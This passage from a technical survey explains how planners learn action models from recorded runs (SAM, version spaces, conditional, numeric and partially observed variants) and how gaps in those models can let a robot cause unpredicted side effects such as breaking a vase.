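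The safest remedy Bakshi and Bose tested limits the search according to how much the scores err on the planner's own proposals. They estimated this error from 100 ranked pairs. They note that the method can't detect a bias that the scoring model shares with the person who ranks the pairs. If both overlook the broken vase, for example, the calibration won't show the error.

#### Adding the forgotten condition

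Somebody who remembers the vase can add "the vase is not broken" to the goal. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a stricter requirement, in which a condition must stay false throughout the plan. This also rules out temporary changes, such as opening a gate and later closing it. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early.

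When the model is complete, either form repairs an underspecified goal, but it can't make up for a missing fluent or effect. Without a fluent for broken vases, nobody can write the condition. If the fluent exists but the crossing lacks the effect, the hall route satisfies the new goal with a score of 0. Forbidding broken vases also makes spurious effects more harmful. A false "vase broken" effect on the yard route would have added 1 to its score, but now it rules out the route, and if that is the only route, no plan remains.

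An indirect way around both gaps is to forbid something that the model predicts correctly. The rule "the robot is never in the hall" protects the vase whether or not the model can represent it. But the rule also keeps the robot out of the hall when the vase is in a cupboard, and it helps only if somebody already knows which room the model is wrong about.

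## What a learner with guarantees secures

*Safe Action Model* (SAM) learning derives restrictions like "the robot is never in the hall" from the recordings alone, by forbidding an action wherever the recordings don't determine its result. Stern and Juba developed the approach for concrete actions in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), and Juba and colleagues extended it to lifted actions in 2021. They wanted plans that are certain to work on the first attempt, such as plans for tiny medical robots that deliver drugs inside a patient and can't replan after a failure.

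### Three rules and a cautious starting point

Juba and colleagues write a state as a full set of literals, with either the fluent or its negation for every fluent in the vocabulary. A transition (s, a, s′) then supports three inferences about the action a:

1. A literal that is false in s is not a precondition of a.
2. A literal that is false in s′ is not an effect of a.
3. A literal that is false in s and true in s′ is an effect of a.

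A model is *consistent* with the recordings if it satisfies these rules for every transition. Usually many models do, and SAM picks a very cautious one. It starts with no effects and with every literal as a precondition of every action, including contradictory pairs such as "vase broken" and "vase not broken", so no action is possible at first. For each transition, it then removes the action's preconditions that were false beforehand (rule 1) and adds the effects that appeared (rule 3). It doesn't need rule 2, because it only adds effects that occur in the recordings. The model leaves out any action that isn't in the recordings.

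The result is a *safe* model. A learned model M′ is safe with respect to the real model M if, for every state s and action a,

$$\mathrm{pre}_{M'}(a) \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\mathrm{pre}_{M}(a) \subseteq s \;\text{ and }\; a_{M'}(s) = a_{M}(s)\big),$$

where a<sub>M</sub>(s) is the state that follows s when the agent takes a according to M. Whenever the learned model permits an action, the agent can really take it, and the predicted next state is right. "Safe" therefore doesn't mean harmless. A safe model may permit a robot to break every vase in the house, provided that it predicts each breakage.

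Consistency is a much weaker property. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model in which all effects are correct but no action has preconditions. No recording of successful actions can contradict it, yet a planner that uses it may produce a plan in which a truck unloads a package it isn't carrying. They note that several well-known learners, including FAMA and LOCM, guarantee only consistency. For avoiding side effects, a consistent model that lacks an effect is more troublesome than one that lacks preconditions.

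### An effect that nobody saw stays a precondition

SAM's models can lack effects too. The proof that they are safe shows why this doesn't make their predictions wrong.

Suppose an action has the effect "vase broken", but SAM's model omits it. Since actions always have the same effects, the vase was broken after every recorded use of the action. If it had been intact before any of those uses, rule 3 would have added the effect, so it must have been broken before all of them. Rule 1 removes a precondition only if it was false before some recorded use, so "vase broken" is still a precondition. The model therefore permits the action only when the vase is already broken, and the missing effect makes no difference.

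SAM's model still relies on the frame assumption, but its extra preconditions ensure that it predicts no change only in states where that prediction is correct.

The delivery example shows how the two kinds of learner differ. Suppose the recordings contain two hall crossings, both from a house where the vase, the shelf and the doorway were already damaged. No fluent in the table changed during either crossing, so each column gives the value both before and after the crossing.

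| Fluent | First crossing | Second crossing | Precondition that SAM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | false | false | not delivered |
| gate-open | false | true | none |
| rug-muddy | true | false | none |
| vase-broken | true | true | vase-broken |
| shelf-toppled | true | true | shelf-toppled |
| doorway-blocked | true | true | doorway-blocked |

Six fluents give 12 literals, and the learner starts by treating all of them as preconditions. The first crossing removes the six that were false, and the second removes two more because the gate and the rug had different values than in the first. Four preconditions remain, and the list of effects stays empty.

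A model in which the crossing has no effects and no preconditions on these fluents is also consistent with both recordings. Juba and colleagues describe an older learner, ARMS, as designed to explain the recordings succinctly, and that preference would favor this model. In a tidy house, the model permits the crossing and predicts no side effects, so a planner that minimizes side effects chooses the hall over the yard and breaks the vase.

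With SAM's model, the robot can't cross the hall while the vase is standing. If the recordings cover the yard route well enough, the planner sends the robot through the yard. It avoids the damage without any evidence that crossing the hall causes damage, and it would have avoided a harmless crossing just as strictly.

With a single recorded crossing of a tidy hall, rule 1 would remove the three odd preconditions and rule 3 would add the three effects. The model would then permit the crossing and predict all the damage. If the shelf had already toppled and the doorway was already blocked before that crossing, SAM would learn only that crossing breaks the vase, and would still require a toppled shelf and a blocked doorway.

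A cleverer learner could not safely drop the requirement of a broken vase from these recordings alone. No engineer would take the requirement seriously, but it fits the recordings, and Juba and colleagues prove that SAM's model permits every plan that any safe and consistent model permits. A learner that allows an agent to cross a hall with no broken vase on this evidence is relying on background knowledge or guessing.

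### Exact counts over fewer plans

Neither of these papers discusses side effects, so the following is an inference from the definition of a safe model. In any plan that the model permits from a known initial state, the robot can take the first action, and the predicted next state is correct. The same then holds for each later action, so the predicted final state is also correct. The predicted number of changed fluents is therefore exact, as is any weighted sum of them, as long as the vocabulary contains the fluents in question.

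This also removes the selection effect that makes gaps worse as a planner searches longer. Under a safe model, no permitted plan can look better than it is, so comparing a million plans is no riskier than comparing two. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, because plans run exactly as the learned model predicts, other notions of safety can also be enforced, such as keeping some safety score above a threshold.

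The drawback is that the model may rule out the best plan. Suppose the front path, which takes 12 actions and has no side effects, appears only in recordings made after the shelf fell. SAM then makes a fallen shelf a precondition for taking that path. In a tidy house, the planner therefore takes the yard route and correctly predicts 2 side effects, although the front path would cause none. If every recording of the yard route also began with a muddy rug, the planner would find no plan.

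For other agents' goals, the guarantee is one-sided, because a safe model never overstates what an agent can do but may understate it. Any route in the model by which the beaver can reach the tree after the truck has finished is real, but the model may lack other routes that exist. The score may therefore include goals that the truck hasn't blocked. Among goals that are reachable in the model at the start, the predicted number of blocked goals is at least the true number.

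The problem arises when the model wrongly treats a goal as unreachable at the start. Suppose the vocabulary has a fluent for rain, and it was raining in every recording of beavers. SAM then requires rain for every movement a beaver makes. On a dry day, the tree appears out of reach from the start and goes unprotected, just as it would if the model falsely required beavers to swim. The same caution that protects others when applied to the truck's actions therefore leaves the beaver unprotected when applied to the beaver's actions.

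### How many recordings it takes

SAM's model is safe after any number of recordings, including none, when it permits nothing. More data makes it less restrictive. Juba and colleagues calculate how many recorded runs are enough for the model to be useful, if the recorded problems and the new ones come from the same probability distribution. With at least

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2\ln 3 \cdot S + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

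runs, SAM returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that fails to solve a new solvable problem with probability at most ε.

S measures the size of the lifted model. For each fluent and each action, it counts the ways to fill the fluent's parameters with action parameters of the right type. Each of these S facts can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent in the preconditions, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3<sup>2S</sup> possible models. A model is inadequate if it would be too restrictive for more than a fraction ε of runs. An inadequate model survives m runs with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, and adding up this probability over all inadequate models gives the bound.

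The paper's example has a truck that moves between locations and carries packages:

| Fluent | move(truck, from, to) | load(package, truck, location) | unload(package, truck, location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck is at location | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| package is on truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to S = 6. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 6 + 2.9957) ≈ 323.6, which rounds up to 324 runs. The actions in the example also refer to a package's location. If we count that as a separate fluent, S is 8 and the bound is 412 runs.

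Learning with a richer vocabulary requires more data. A fact about the whole house, such as vase-broken, has no parameters, so it adds 1 to S for each action. In the three-action example, two such facts would double S from 6 to 12 and raise the requirement from 324 runs to 588. The requirement grows only linearly with S. Mordoch and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that SAM's data requirement is optimal for learners that guarantee safety.

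Lifting reduces the number of runs required by far more than this. Stern and Juba's 2017 bound for concrete actions depends on the number of actions. A similar truck problem with one package and three locations has 12 concrete actions, and the bound requires 7,258 runs at the same error rates. With ten locations, there are 110 concrete actions and the bound requires nearly 149,000 runs. The lifted bound doesn't depend on the number of locations.

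On benchmarks, SAM needs much less data than the theorem suggests. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from the International Planning Competition. It recovered the real model from one run in 11 of them and needed two runs in the other. On the largest *floortile* problem it needed 16 transitions, compared with 52 for FAMA. These domains are probably easier to learn than a house. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) added extra parameters to the actions in four such domains, so that more facts could be relevant to each action, and the number of distinct transitions rose by a factor of 10 to 30.

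The condition about the distribution matters a great deal for side effects, because the guarantee covers only houses similar to those in the training runs. A thousand runs from a house where the vase is already broken satisfy the bound, but houses with an intact vase are so rare in that distribution that failing in them adds little to the error that ε limits.

The theorem also guarantees only that the planner will find some plan. Its proof shows something stronger that seems more useful here. With probability at least 1 − ε, the model permits the plan that the source of the recordings would have used for the new problem. Stern and Juba allow this source to be any planner or a human expert. If the source always chooses a plan with the fewest side effects, then with the same probability the model permits such a plan for the new problem, and because the counts are exact, a planner that minimizes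 side effects will find one equally good. This is again an inference, though a short one, and it suggests that careful demonstrators are worth having even if their recordings contain hardly any damage to learn from. SAM would learn exactly what the crossing breaks from recordings of people who always rush through the hall, but those recordings might not contain the yard route at all.

### The effects that the data leave open

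SAM's model doesn't tell a planner whether it forbids the crossing of a tidy hall because the robot really can't cross or because nobody has tried. Aineto and Scala keep more of the information in the recordings. They use a *version space*, an idea from the 1980s in which a learner stores the boundaries of the set of all hypotheses that fit the data. For the effects of an action a, the boundaries are

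$$\bigcup_{(s,a,s')} (s' \setminus s) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{eff}(a) \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{(s,a,s')} s'.$$

The lower boundary contains every literal that became true in some recorded use of the action. The upper boundary contains every literal that was true after all recorded uses, because any other literal would break rule 2. Stern and Juba had already stated both boundaries. Aineto and Scala prove that every set of literals between them is consistent with the recordings, so the boundaries exactly describe all the consistent sets.

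The literals in the upper boundary but not in the lower one are the *possible effects*, which the recordings neither show nor rule out. For the two recorded hall crossings, the lower boundary is empty and the upper boundary contains vase-broken, shelf-toppled, doorway-blocked and "not delivered". These four are the possible effects, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 consistent sets of effects. Muddying the rug is not a possible effect, because the rug was clean after one of the crossings.

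Aineto and Scala also prove that SAM's cautious preconditions include every possible effect. Any two consistent sets of effects differ only in literals that were true before every recorded use of the action. The cautious preconditions require those literals to be true already, so all consistent sets give the same predictions wherever SAM allows the action, and SAM can ignore the possible effects.

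The preconditions also have two boundaries. The first is SAM's list, and the second starts with no preconditions and becomes stricter only when the recordings include failed attempts. If the robot tried to cross a tidy hall and failed, at least one of vase-broken, shelf-toppled and doorway-blocked would have to be a real precondition, and the second boundary would contain these three alternatives.

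Aineto and Scala build two models from the boundaries. A *sound* model contains only transitions that can really happen, which is what Juba and colleagues call safe. A *complete* model contains every transition that can really happen, and perhaps others. "Complete" means that the model includes every transition consistent with the recordings, not that it lists all the effects of an action. Such a model has to allow an action several alternative results, so a crossing of the tidy hall may end with any combination of the three kinds of damage. Plans from a complete model may fail, but if the model contains no plan for a task, the task has no solution.

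On test transitions from four planning domains, the complete model was generally better at predicting which actions would work when there was little data, but the sound model was better once there was more. The sound model did best in a block-stacking domain, where the real preconditions are strict and there were the most failed attempts per success. Aineto and Scala conclude that the two models complement each other.

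They seem complementary for the beaver's goals too. On a dry day the complete model still lets the beaver walk to the tree, so a method that used it for the beaver would keep the tree on its list of goals to protect. This helps only if the recordings include a beaver that tried and failed to enter an oily cell. Without any failures, the complete model has no preconditions, so it lets beavers walk through oil. One failure in the rain might be enough, if the absence of oil is the only literal that held before every successful step but not before the failed one.

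### A lower and an upper count of side effects

Possible effects let a planner give a range for the number of side effects instead of a single number. This use of version spaces is also an inference, since Aineto and Scala don't apply them to side effects. For a plan that the robot can certainly carry out, the lower bound counts the fluents that end up changed under every consistent model, and the upper bound counts those that end up changed under at least one. A program can calculate both by tracking the possible values of each fluent through the plan. A certain effect fixes the fluent's value, and a possible effect adds a second possible value.

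If the robot can cross a tidy hall and the recordings leave nothing uncertain about the yard, the yard route has exactly 2 side effects and the hall route has between 0 and 3. ("Not delivered" makes no difference, because the robot crosses before it delivers.) These ranges overlap, so the planner needs a rule for choosing between the routes.

| Score to minimize | Hall | Yard | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
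| Lower count | 0 | 2 | hall |
| Upper count | 3 | 2 | yard |
| Expected count, if each possible effect has probability ½ | 1.5 | 2 | hall |
| Largest regret | 1 | 2 | hall |

Zhang and colleagues use their questions to minimize the regret in the last row. Choosing the hall may cause at most one more side effect than the yard would have, while choosing the yard may cause two more than the hall would have.

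In the real house the hall has 3 side effects, so only the upper count leads to the better route. In a house where crossing the hall is harmless, though, the upper count makes the planner muddy a rug and leave a gate open unnecessarily. With a large vocabulary and few recordings, nearly every action has so many possible effects that the upper counts may hardly distinguish between plans. But the planner, or the person who supervises it, can still see from the range that the hall's 0 does not show that the hall has no side effects. A question about three named fluents is also much easier to answer than a general request to list everything that could go wrong.

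The probability of ½ comes from older work on incomplete models. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let an engineer mark certain preconditions and effects as possible and estimate the probability that each is real. If there is no estimate, the probability is set to ½. With K such marks, there are 2<sup>K</sup> possible complete models, and a plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the models under which it reaches the goal.

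In their example, a plan has two actions, and three marks give eight models. The plan fails only if the first action needs a fact that is false at the start and the second action doesn't achieve the goal by itself. This happens in two of the eight models, so the robustness is 3/4. If the engineer puts the probability that the first action needs the fact at 0.9, the robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

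Nguyen and colleagues measure the chance of reaching the goal, but the same models could be used to measure the chance of staying within a given number of side effects. The hall route has at most 2 side effects with probability 7/8, and the yard route has at most 2 with certainty. These comparisons depend on the weights given to the possible effects. The expected count favours the yard only if the three possible effects have an average probability above 2/3. An engineer who marks an effect as possible has usually thought about it, but a version space produces the marks mechanically, and no evidence supports giving each one a weight of ½. Someone familiar with robots and vases would give the breakage a higher weight than "the crossing cancels the delivery".

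A possible effect also differs from a random one in that it happens either every time or never. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. If it does, every attempt to lift one fails, so trying again doesn't help. Similarly, if a company used one learned model in a thousand houses with the same kind of hall, crossing the hall would break either all the vases or none. The expected number of broken vases is the same as for independent accidents, but the company can't rely on the actual number being close to it.

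In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) prove that calculating robustness exactly is, in general, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They also present a planner, PISA, that uses robustness to guide its search instead of translating the whole problem into another form. PISA handles much larger problems than the translation does.

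Whether an action has a possible effect doesn't change, so one trial is enough to find out. Percassi, Saetti and Scala (2026) use this in *Planning with Uncertain Action Models*, where the agent learns an action's true effects when it first takes the action and can rely on them afterwards. They mention action model learning as one source of uncertainty about effects, when the data fit more than one model. Their planner looks for a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the true effects turn out to be, and they prove that this is no harder in principle than classical planning. However, each action comes with an explicit list of alternative effects, so an action with ten possible effects, each present or absent, could need a list of 1,024 alternatives.

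Such a strategy suits damage that the robot can repair. A robot that can lift shelves, and whose goal includes an upright shelf, can cross the hall, check whether the shelf has fallen, and put it back if necessary. But if the goal includes an intact vase and nothing can mend a vase, no valid strategy crosses the hall, because one possible result would make the goal unreachable. Learning by trial has the same limitation. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) uses both a safe, risk-averse model and an optimistic one to direct exploration towards informative actions, and crossing a tidy hall would be very informative but could break a vase.

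### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for SAM and for version spaces hold only relative to the vocabulary that the learner receives in advance. If that vocabulary has no fluent for broken vases, SAM can't keep "vase broken" as a precondition. It would permit the crossing as soon as the other fluents allowed it, and its count would be exact for those fluents but would omit the vase.

The learner must also observe every fluent in every state. Mordoch and colleagues consider this realistic for web applications, whose logs contain each request and who made it. A household log is more likely to have gaps. Suppose it contains "vase broken" only when someone reports a breakage, and otherwise treats the vase as intact. If a crossing breaks the vase and nobody reports it, the log lists the vase as intact before and after. SAM then removes the precondition, adds no effect, permits the crossing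 and predicts no damage. The safety proof doesn't apply because it assumes full observation, and the error can't be detected from the log.

The guarantees require actions to have the same effects every time. If a crossing breaks the vase only once in a hundred times, SAM can wrongly classify crossing as harmless after a few recordings in which the vase survives. If the recordings include both outcomes, SAM predicts a broken vase every time. In Aineto and Scala's algorithm, no set of effects fits both outcomes, so the version space becomes empty, which at least shows that an assumption is wrong. Deng and Juba's *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (2026) extends the approach to random effects, provided that each action has only a few possible outcomes. Other versions cover effects that depend on the situation (*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, 2024), numeric quantities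 (*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, 2023), and partially observed states.

The original algorithm also assumes that one agent acts at a time. Suppose the robot crosses the hall while a cleaner dusts it, and the vase breaks. Mordoch and colleagues' multi-agent version records that at least one of the two actions breaks vases, and leaves both out of the model until further recordings show which. If the vase survived in a recording where the robot crossed alone, the algorithm could conclude that dusting breaks vases and crossing does not.

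## Effects that common learners cannot express

SAM's guarantee depends on a format that can express what the actions really do. If the format cannot express an effect, more recordings of that effect do not help. The delivery example has avoided this problem so far by treating "vase-broken" as a single fact about the house. A house with several vases needs a lifted fluent, broken(v), and then it matters which vases an action's effects can refer to.

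### Objects that the action does not name

A STRIPS action can change a fact only if every object in that fact is one of the action's parameters. Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, give the example of picking up block x, which uncovers block y. The action must also have y as a parameter, although x alone is enough to say what to pick up. The action cross-hall(robot) has no vase parameter, so its effects can't include broken(v) for any v.

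Lifted SAM builds preconditions and effects only from facts about an action's parameters. When a recorded crossing breaks vase 3, which is not one of the crossing's parameters, the learned model can't include that effect. It can't keep "broken" as a precondition either, the safeguard that prevented wrong predictions in the previous section. The model therefore permits the crossing and predicts no damage, however many breakages the recordings contain. This doesn't contradict the safety proof, which assumes that real effects involve only the parameters.

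The simplest repair is to add a parameter. The action cross-hall(robot, v) can require v to be in the hall and have the effect broken(v). But the planner then chooses v. If the hall contains two vases, the planner picks one and predicts that the other survives. If the hall is empty, the planner can't have the robot cross. More parameters also require more data. Two different parameters can fill a fluent such as next-to(x, y) in 6 ways if the action has three suitable parameters, and in 20 ways if it has five. By Juba and colleagues' bound, with both error rates at 5%, each additional way adds about 44 runs, so going from three parameters to five adds about 615 runs for this fluent alone.

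The recordings must also include the vase's name, unless the learner can work out which object is meant. Jansen and colleagues' algorithm, SYNTH, does this by finding preconditions that only one object satisfies. If the log contains unstack(x), for example, the block under x is the only z for which on(x, z) is true. "The vase in the hall" identifies an object in the same way only if the hall contains exactly one vase.

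A second repair is a *conditional effect*, which happens only if some condition holds when the agent acts. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A program can translate conditional effects into plain STRIPS, but Stern and Juba note that the resulting problem can be significantly larger. The third repair is a *quantified effect*, which applies to every object that meets a condition, such as "every vase in the hall breaks". This description is correct for any number of vases, including none.

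### Learning conditions by elimination

Conditional-SAM, the algorithm in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, keeps SAM's guarantee for these richer effects. Somebody must tell it the largest number of literals, n, in any condition. It also assumes full observation, and that each action has at most one condition for any given result. For every action and every possible result, it starts with a list of all conditions of up to n literals, plus "always". It removes preconditions just as SAM does, and each transition also shortens the lists of conditions:

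- If a literal is false after the action, no condition that held beforehand produces it.
- If a literal became true, some condition that held beforehand produced it, so the program deletes all conditions that did not hold.

Suppose crossing the hall breaks the vase only if the robot is carrying a parcel. The fluents are carrying, lights-on and broken, and n is 1, so there are seven candidate conditions for the effect "broken": six literals and "always". In the first recording, the robot carries a parcel with the lights on, and an intact vase breaks. This eliminates "not carrying", "lights off" and "broken". In the second recording, the robot crosses empty-handed in the dark and the vase does not break, which eliminates "always" and "not broken".

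"Carrying" and "lights on" both remain as candidate conditions for the breakage, and the recordings don't show which is right. The model therefore permits the crossing only when both hold, predicting a breakage, or when neither holds, predicting none. If the vase survives a third crossing, made empty-handed with the lights on, "carrying" is the only candidate left.

For quantified effects, the program adds variables that can stand for any object. It can then rule out "every vase in the hall breaks" if a single vase in the hall survives a crossing.

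The data requirement rises steeply with n. For F fluents and A concrete actions, the sufficient number of runs is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 3\,|F||A| + 2\ln 2\,|F||A|\left(\frac{2e|F|}{n}\right)^{n} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With six fluents, five actions and both error rates at 5%, this comes to about 28,000 runs for n = 1, 222,000 for n = 2 and 1.07 million for n = 3. The paper proves that the number of runs grows exponentially in n for every safe learner. The proof uses actions that may have a side effect with an unknown trigger. Such an action might make a forbidden fact true, but only under one particular combination of n other facts. Until a recording shows that the action leaves the forbidden fact false under that combination, a safe model has to forbid the action there.

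Benchmarks need far less data. With up to 80 recorded runs per domain, planners solved every test problem in three of six domains. In two others, CityCar and Briefcase, they solved a quarter or fewer, although the learned preconditions permitted at least 99% of what the real ones permitted. The learned preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory. In CityCar, where the planner manages roads and traffic, planners solved fewer problems when the model was learned from more recordings. The model learned from only one recording lacked the action that destroys roads, which made planning easier.

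### Learning conditions by trial

OHCAM, the algorithm in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, gives up the guarantee and looks for the most plausible explanation. For each fact about an action's parameters, it starts with three hypotheses: the action never changes the fact, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It then adds literals to the conditions one at a time. A hypothesis h with condition C<sub>h</sub> has the score

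$$L(h) = |C_h|\log\alpha + (\mathrm{FP}_h + \mathrm{FN}_h)\log\epsilon,$$

where FP counts predicted changes that didn't happen and FN counts changes that the hypothesis missed. In the robot experiments, α and ε are both 0.1, so with logarithms to base 10, every literal and every wrong prediction costs one point.

Suppose the robot crosses the hall 20 times, passing an intact vase each time, and the vase breaks only on the 4 crossings when the robot carries a parcel. "No effect" scores −4, "always breaks" scores −16, and "breaks if carrying" has the highest score, −1. OHCAM adds a literal to a hypothesis only if the new hypothesis would score higher than the current best one if the literal removed every false alarm. It therefore avoids most of the combinations that Conditional-SAM has to list.

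When an action changes an object outside its parameters, OHCAM searches for a chain of facts that connects the object to a parameter. In one of its tasks, a robot wipes a plate and knocks off a soda can that was on it. The plate is a parameter, so OHCAM proposes "every can on the plate". OHCAM can handle the vase in the same way if the vocabulary includes a fact that links the vase to the hall.

OHCAM also chooses its own experiments. It simulates up to 1,000 sequences of four actions, then takes the first action of the sequence for which its leading hypotheses' predictions differ most. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved after 100 actions. Both Conditional-SAM and Cluster and Intersect learned from expert demonstrations. OLAM explored on its own but learns only plain STRIPS effects.

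| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM | Cluster and Intersect | OLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 100 | 98 | 20 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 100 | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| CityCar | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

OLAM solved no tasks in the five domains that need conditional or quantified effects. Cluster and Intersect solved every task in Miconic, an elevator domain, even though their model underestimated how many passengers would board. Visiting a floor twice carries no penalty in Miconic, so the missing effects did not lower the score.

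On a real robot arm, OHCAM learned from 250 actions and then solved all 15 test tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 20% of the tasks in one domain and 40% in the other. According to the paper, experts might omit an effect like the falling can because it seems to be "common knowledge".

OHCAM has three weaknesses for avoiding side effects. If the robot had carried a parcel only once, "no effect" and "breaks if carrying" would both score −1, so OHCAM could mistake a single breakage for a sensor error. OHCAM also creates hypotheses about objects outside the action's parameters only after one of those objects has changed. Until the first vase breaks, it has no hypotheses about vases, so the robot can't use disagreement between hypotheses to decide to test for breakage. In CityCar, where OHCAM solved the fewest tasks, one effect occurs only if the agent destroys a road while a car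 is on it, and learners rarely encounter that combination.

The third weakness is that a robot has to cause damage to learn about it by trial. A human supervised all the robot experiments because some effects were irreversible and could strain the robot's joints. Irreversible effects can also limit exploration. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) trained a neural network to recover STRIPS actions from random walks in which it saw the states and the actions' names but not their arguments. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the network learned the correct model in only 2 of 10 runs. A box in a corner stays there and blocks off regions of the puzzle, so the walks contained too little information. With an added action that pulls boxes back, all 10 runs succeeded.

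Reiter and colleagues also tried a version that allows effects to depend on the state. It learned the exact model in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for the STRIPS version. These domains mostly have plain STRIPS effects, so the extra flexibility was of little use and made learning less reliable.

### Quantities and chance

Some side effects vary in amount, such as a truck's oil leak. N-SAM, from *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, learns numeric effects by linear regression over the quantities that involve an action's parameters. For k such quantities, it needs k + 1 recorded states that are *affinely independent*. When k = 2, this means three points that don't lie on one line. Without these states, N-SAM forbids the action. Even with them, it permits the action only within the *convex hull* of the recorded states, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them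 all.

In the paper's example, an action moves farm workers, and the three quantities are the number of workers on each of two farms and a cost. N-SAM needs at least four recorded states, but the example has only three, (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0). An improved version, N-SAM\*, works in the plane that contains these three points and permits the action in the recorded states and between them, for example at (1.5, 0, 1).

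For nonlinear effects, such as a splash that grows with the square of a car's speed, N-SAM can add powers and products of the quantities up to a chosen degree d. This increases the number of quantities that need data from k to the order of k<sup>d</sup>. N-SAM still cannot learn that a vase breaks only above a certain speed, because its true-or-false effects have no conditions. After one fast crossing that breaks the vase, it would predict that the vase breaks at every speed. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* leaves numeric conditions to future work.

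An action model can represent chance effects only if its format includes probabilities. Suppose each crossing has a 1% chance of breaking an intact vase. A robot needs 299 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakage. With 300 crossings and 3 breakages, OHCAM gives "no effect" a score of −3 and "always breaks" a score of −297. With 3,000 crossings and 30 breakages, the scores are −30 and −2,970. Neither hypothesis can represent a 1% chance, so more data widens the lead of "no effect" even though it is wrong. A table of frequencies built from the same recordings would show the 1% breakage rate.

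*A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018), a survey for human–robot interaction, described learning chance effects from partly observed states as the most understudied combination, with no general approach in sight. Chance effects and partly observed states are likely to occur together in a house.

### Changes that the sensors miss

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) presents two algorithms, one of which, PI-SAM, extends SAM to recordings with gaps. PI-SAM uses a transition to learn about a fact only if the recording shows that fact both before and after the action. If a recording shows an intact vase before a crossing but hides the state afterwards, it proves that the crossing doesn't require a broken vase, but the vase may have broken during the crossing. A learner that dropped the precondition of a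 broken vase and added no effect would then permit the crossing and predict no damage.

If a fact is always hidden, a safe model cannot permit any action, since every action might require the fact or change it. Deleting the fact from the vocabulary makes the model usable again, but it also means ignoring the fact completely.

Between these extremes, Le and colleagues assume that, whenever an action doesn't require a literal and the agent takes it while that literal is false, the recording shows the fact before and after with probability at least η. For concrete actions, the sufficient number of runs is then

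$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon\eta}\left(2\ln 3\,|A||F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If a camera sees the vase half the time, independently before and after a crossing, η is 0.25 and the bound is four times as high as with full observation. If the camera always faces away from the vase afterward, η is 0 and no amount of data is enough. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) points out that earlier research typically hid a random selection of facts in each state. A robot's blind spots are systematic, so results based on randomly hidden facts are probably too optimistic for it.

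The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, combines evidence across transitions. Suppose the vase is intact, the robot takes two actions, and the vase is broken in the next camera image. EPI-SAM records that at least one of the two actions breaks vases. It then searches for plans that reach the goal no matter which of them do.

### Vocabularies that the learner invents

Learners that invent their own fluents could in principle find damage that nobody thought to name. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents SIFT, which invents fluents using only action sequences. A candidate fluent is a set of actions hypothesized to change some fact. SIFT assumes that effects always change the state, so an action never makes a fact true when it is already true. If one action makes a fact true, the next action to change that fact must therefore make it false,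 and vice versa.

In the sequence "pick up o, move, drop o, pick up o", a fact about o that changes with both picking up and dropping passes the consistency test, because it can become true, false and true again. A fact that changes only with picking up fails, because it would have to become true twice in a row. If only crossing the hall changes "vase broken", that fact fails for the same reason once the robot crosses twice. If replacing the vase also changes it, it passes only as long as somebody replaces the vase between every two crossings.

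No algorithm can recover a fluent from action sequences alone if no precondition mentions it. For example, if no precondition mentions broken vases, deleting that fluent from the true model leaves the same possible sequences, so the data would look the same whether or not vases break. The breakage becomes detectable only if it affects later actions, for example if the shards stop the robot. Under SIFT's assumption, an action that breaks a vase must require an intact one, so every change affects which actions are possible. This assumption does not hold for a real robot that can cross a hall again after breaking the vases in it.

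Gösgens and colleagues (2026) also drop some of the action arguments. When the learner observed no fluents, the action sequences contained on average only 55% of the arguments that STRIPS needs, and the learned models were still correct in every domain. A model counts as correct here if it accepts and rejects the same action sequences as the real one, so a model without the vase can also be correct.

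In other versions, the learner observes some facts directly. If it sees broken(v) for every vase in every state, it can learn which actions change that fact even if no action depends on it. A more realistic version reveals only *local* facts, which involve at least one argument of an action the agent could take now. If no action has the vase as an argument, the agent can't see that the vase is broken, but it can see that the vase is in the hall if the hall is an argument of an available action.

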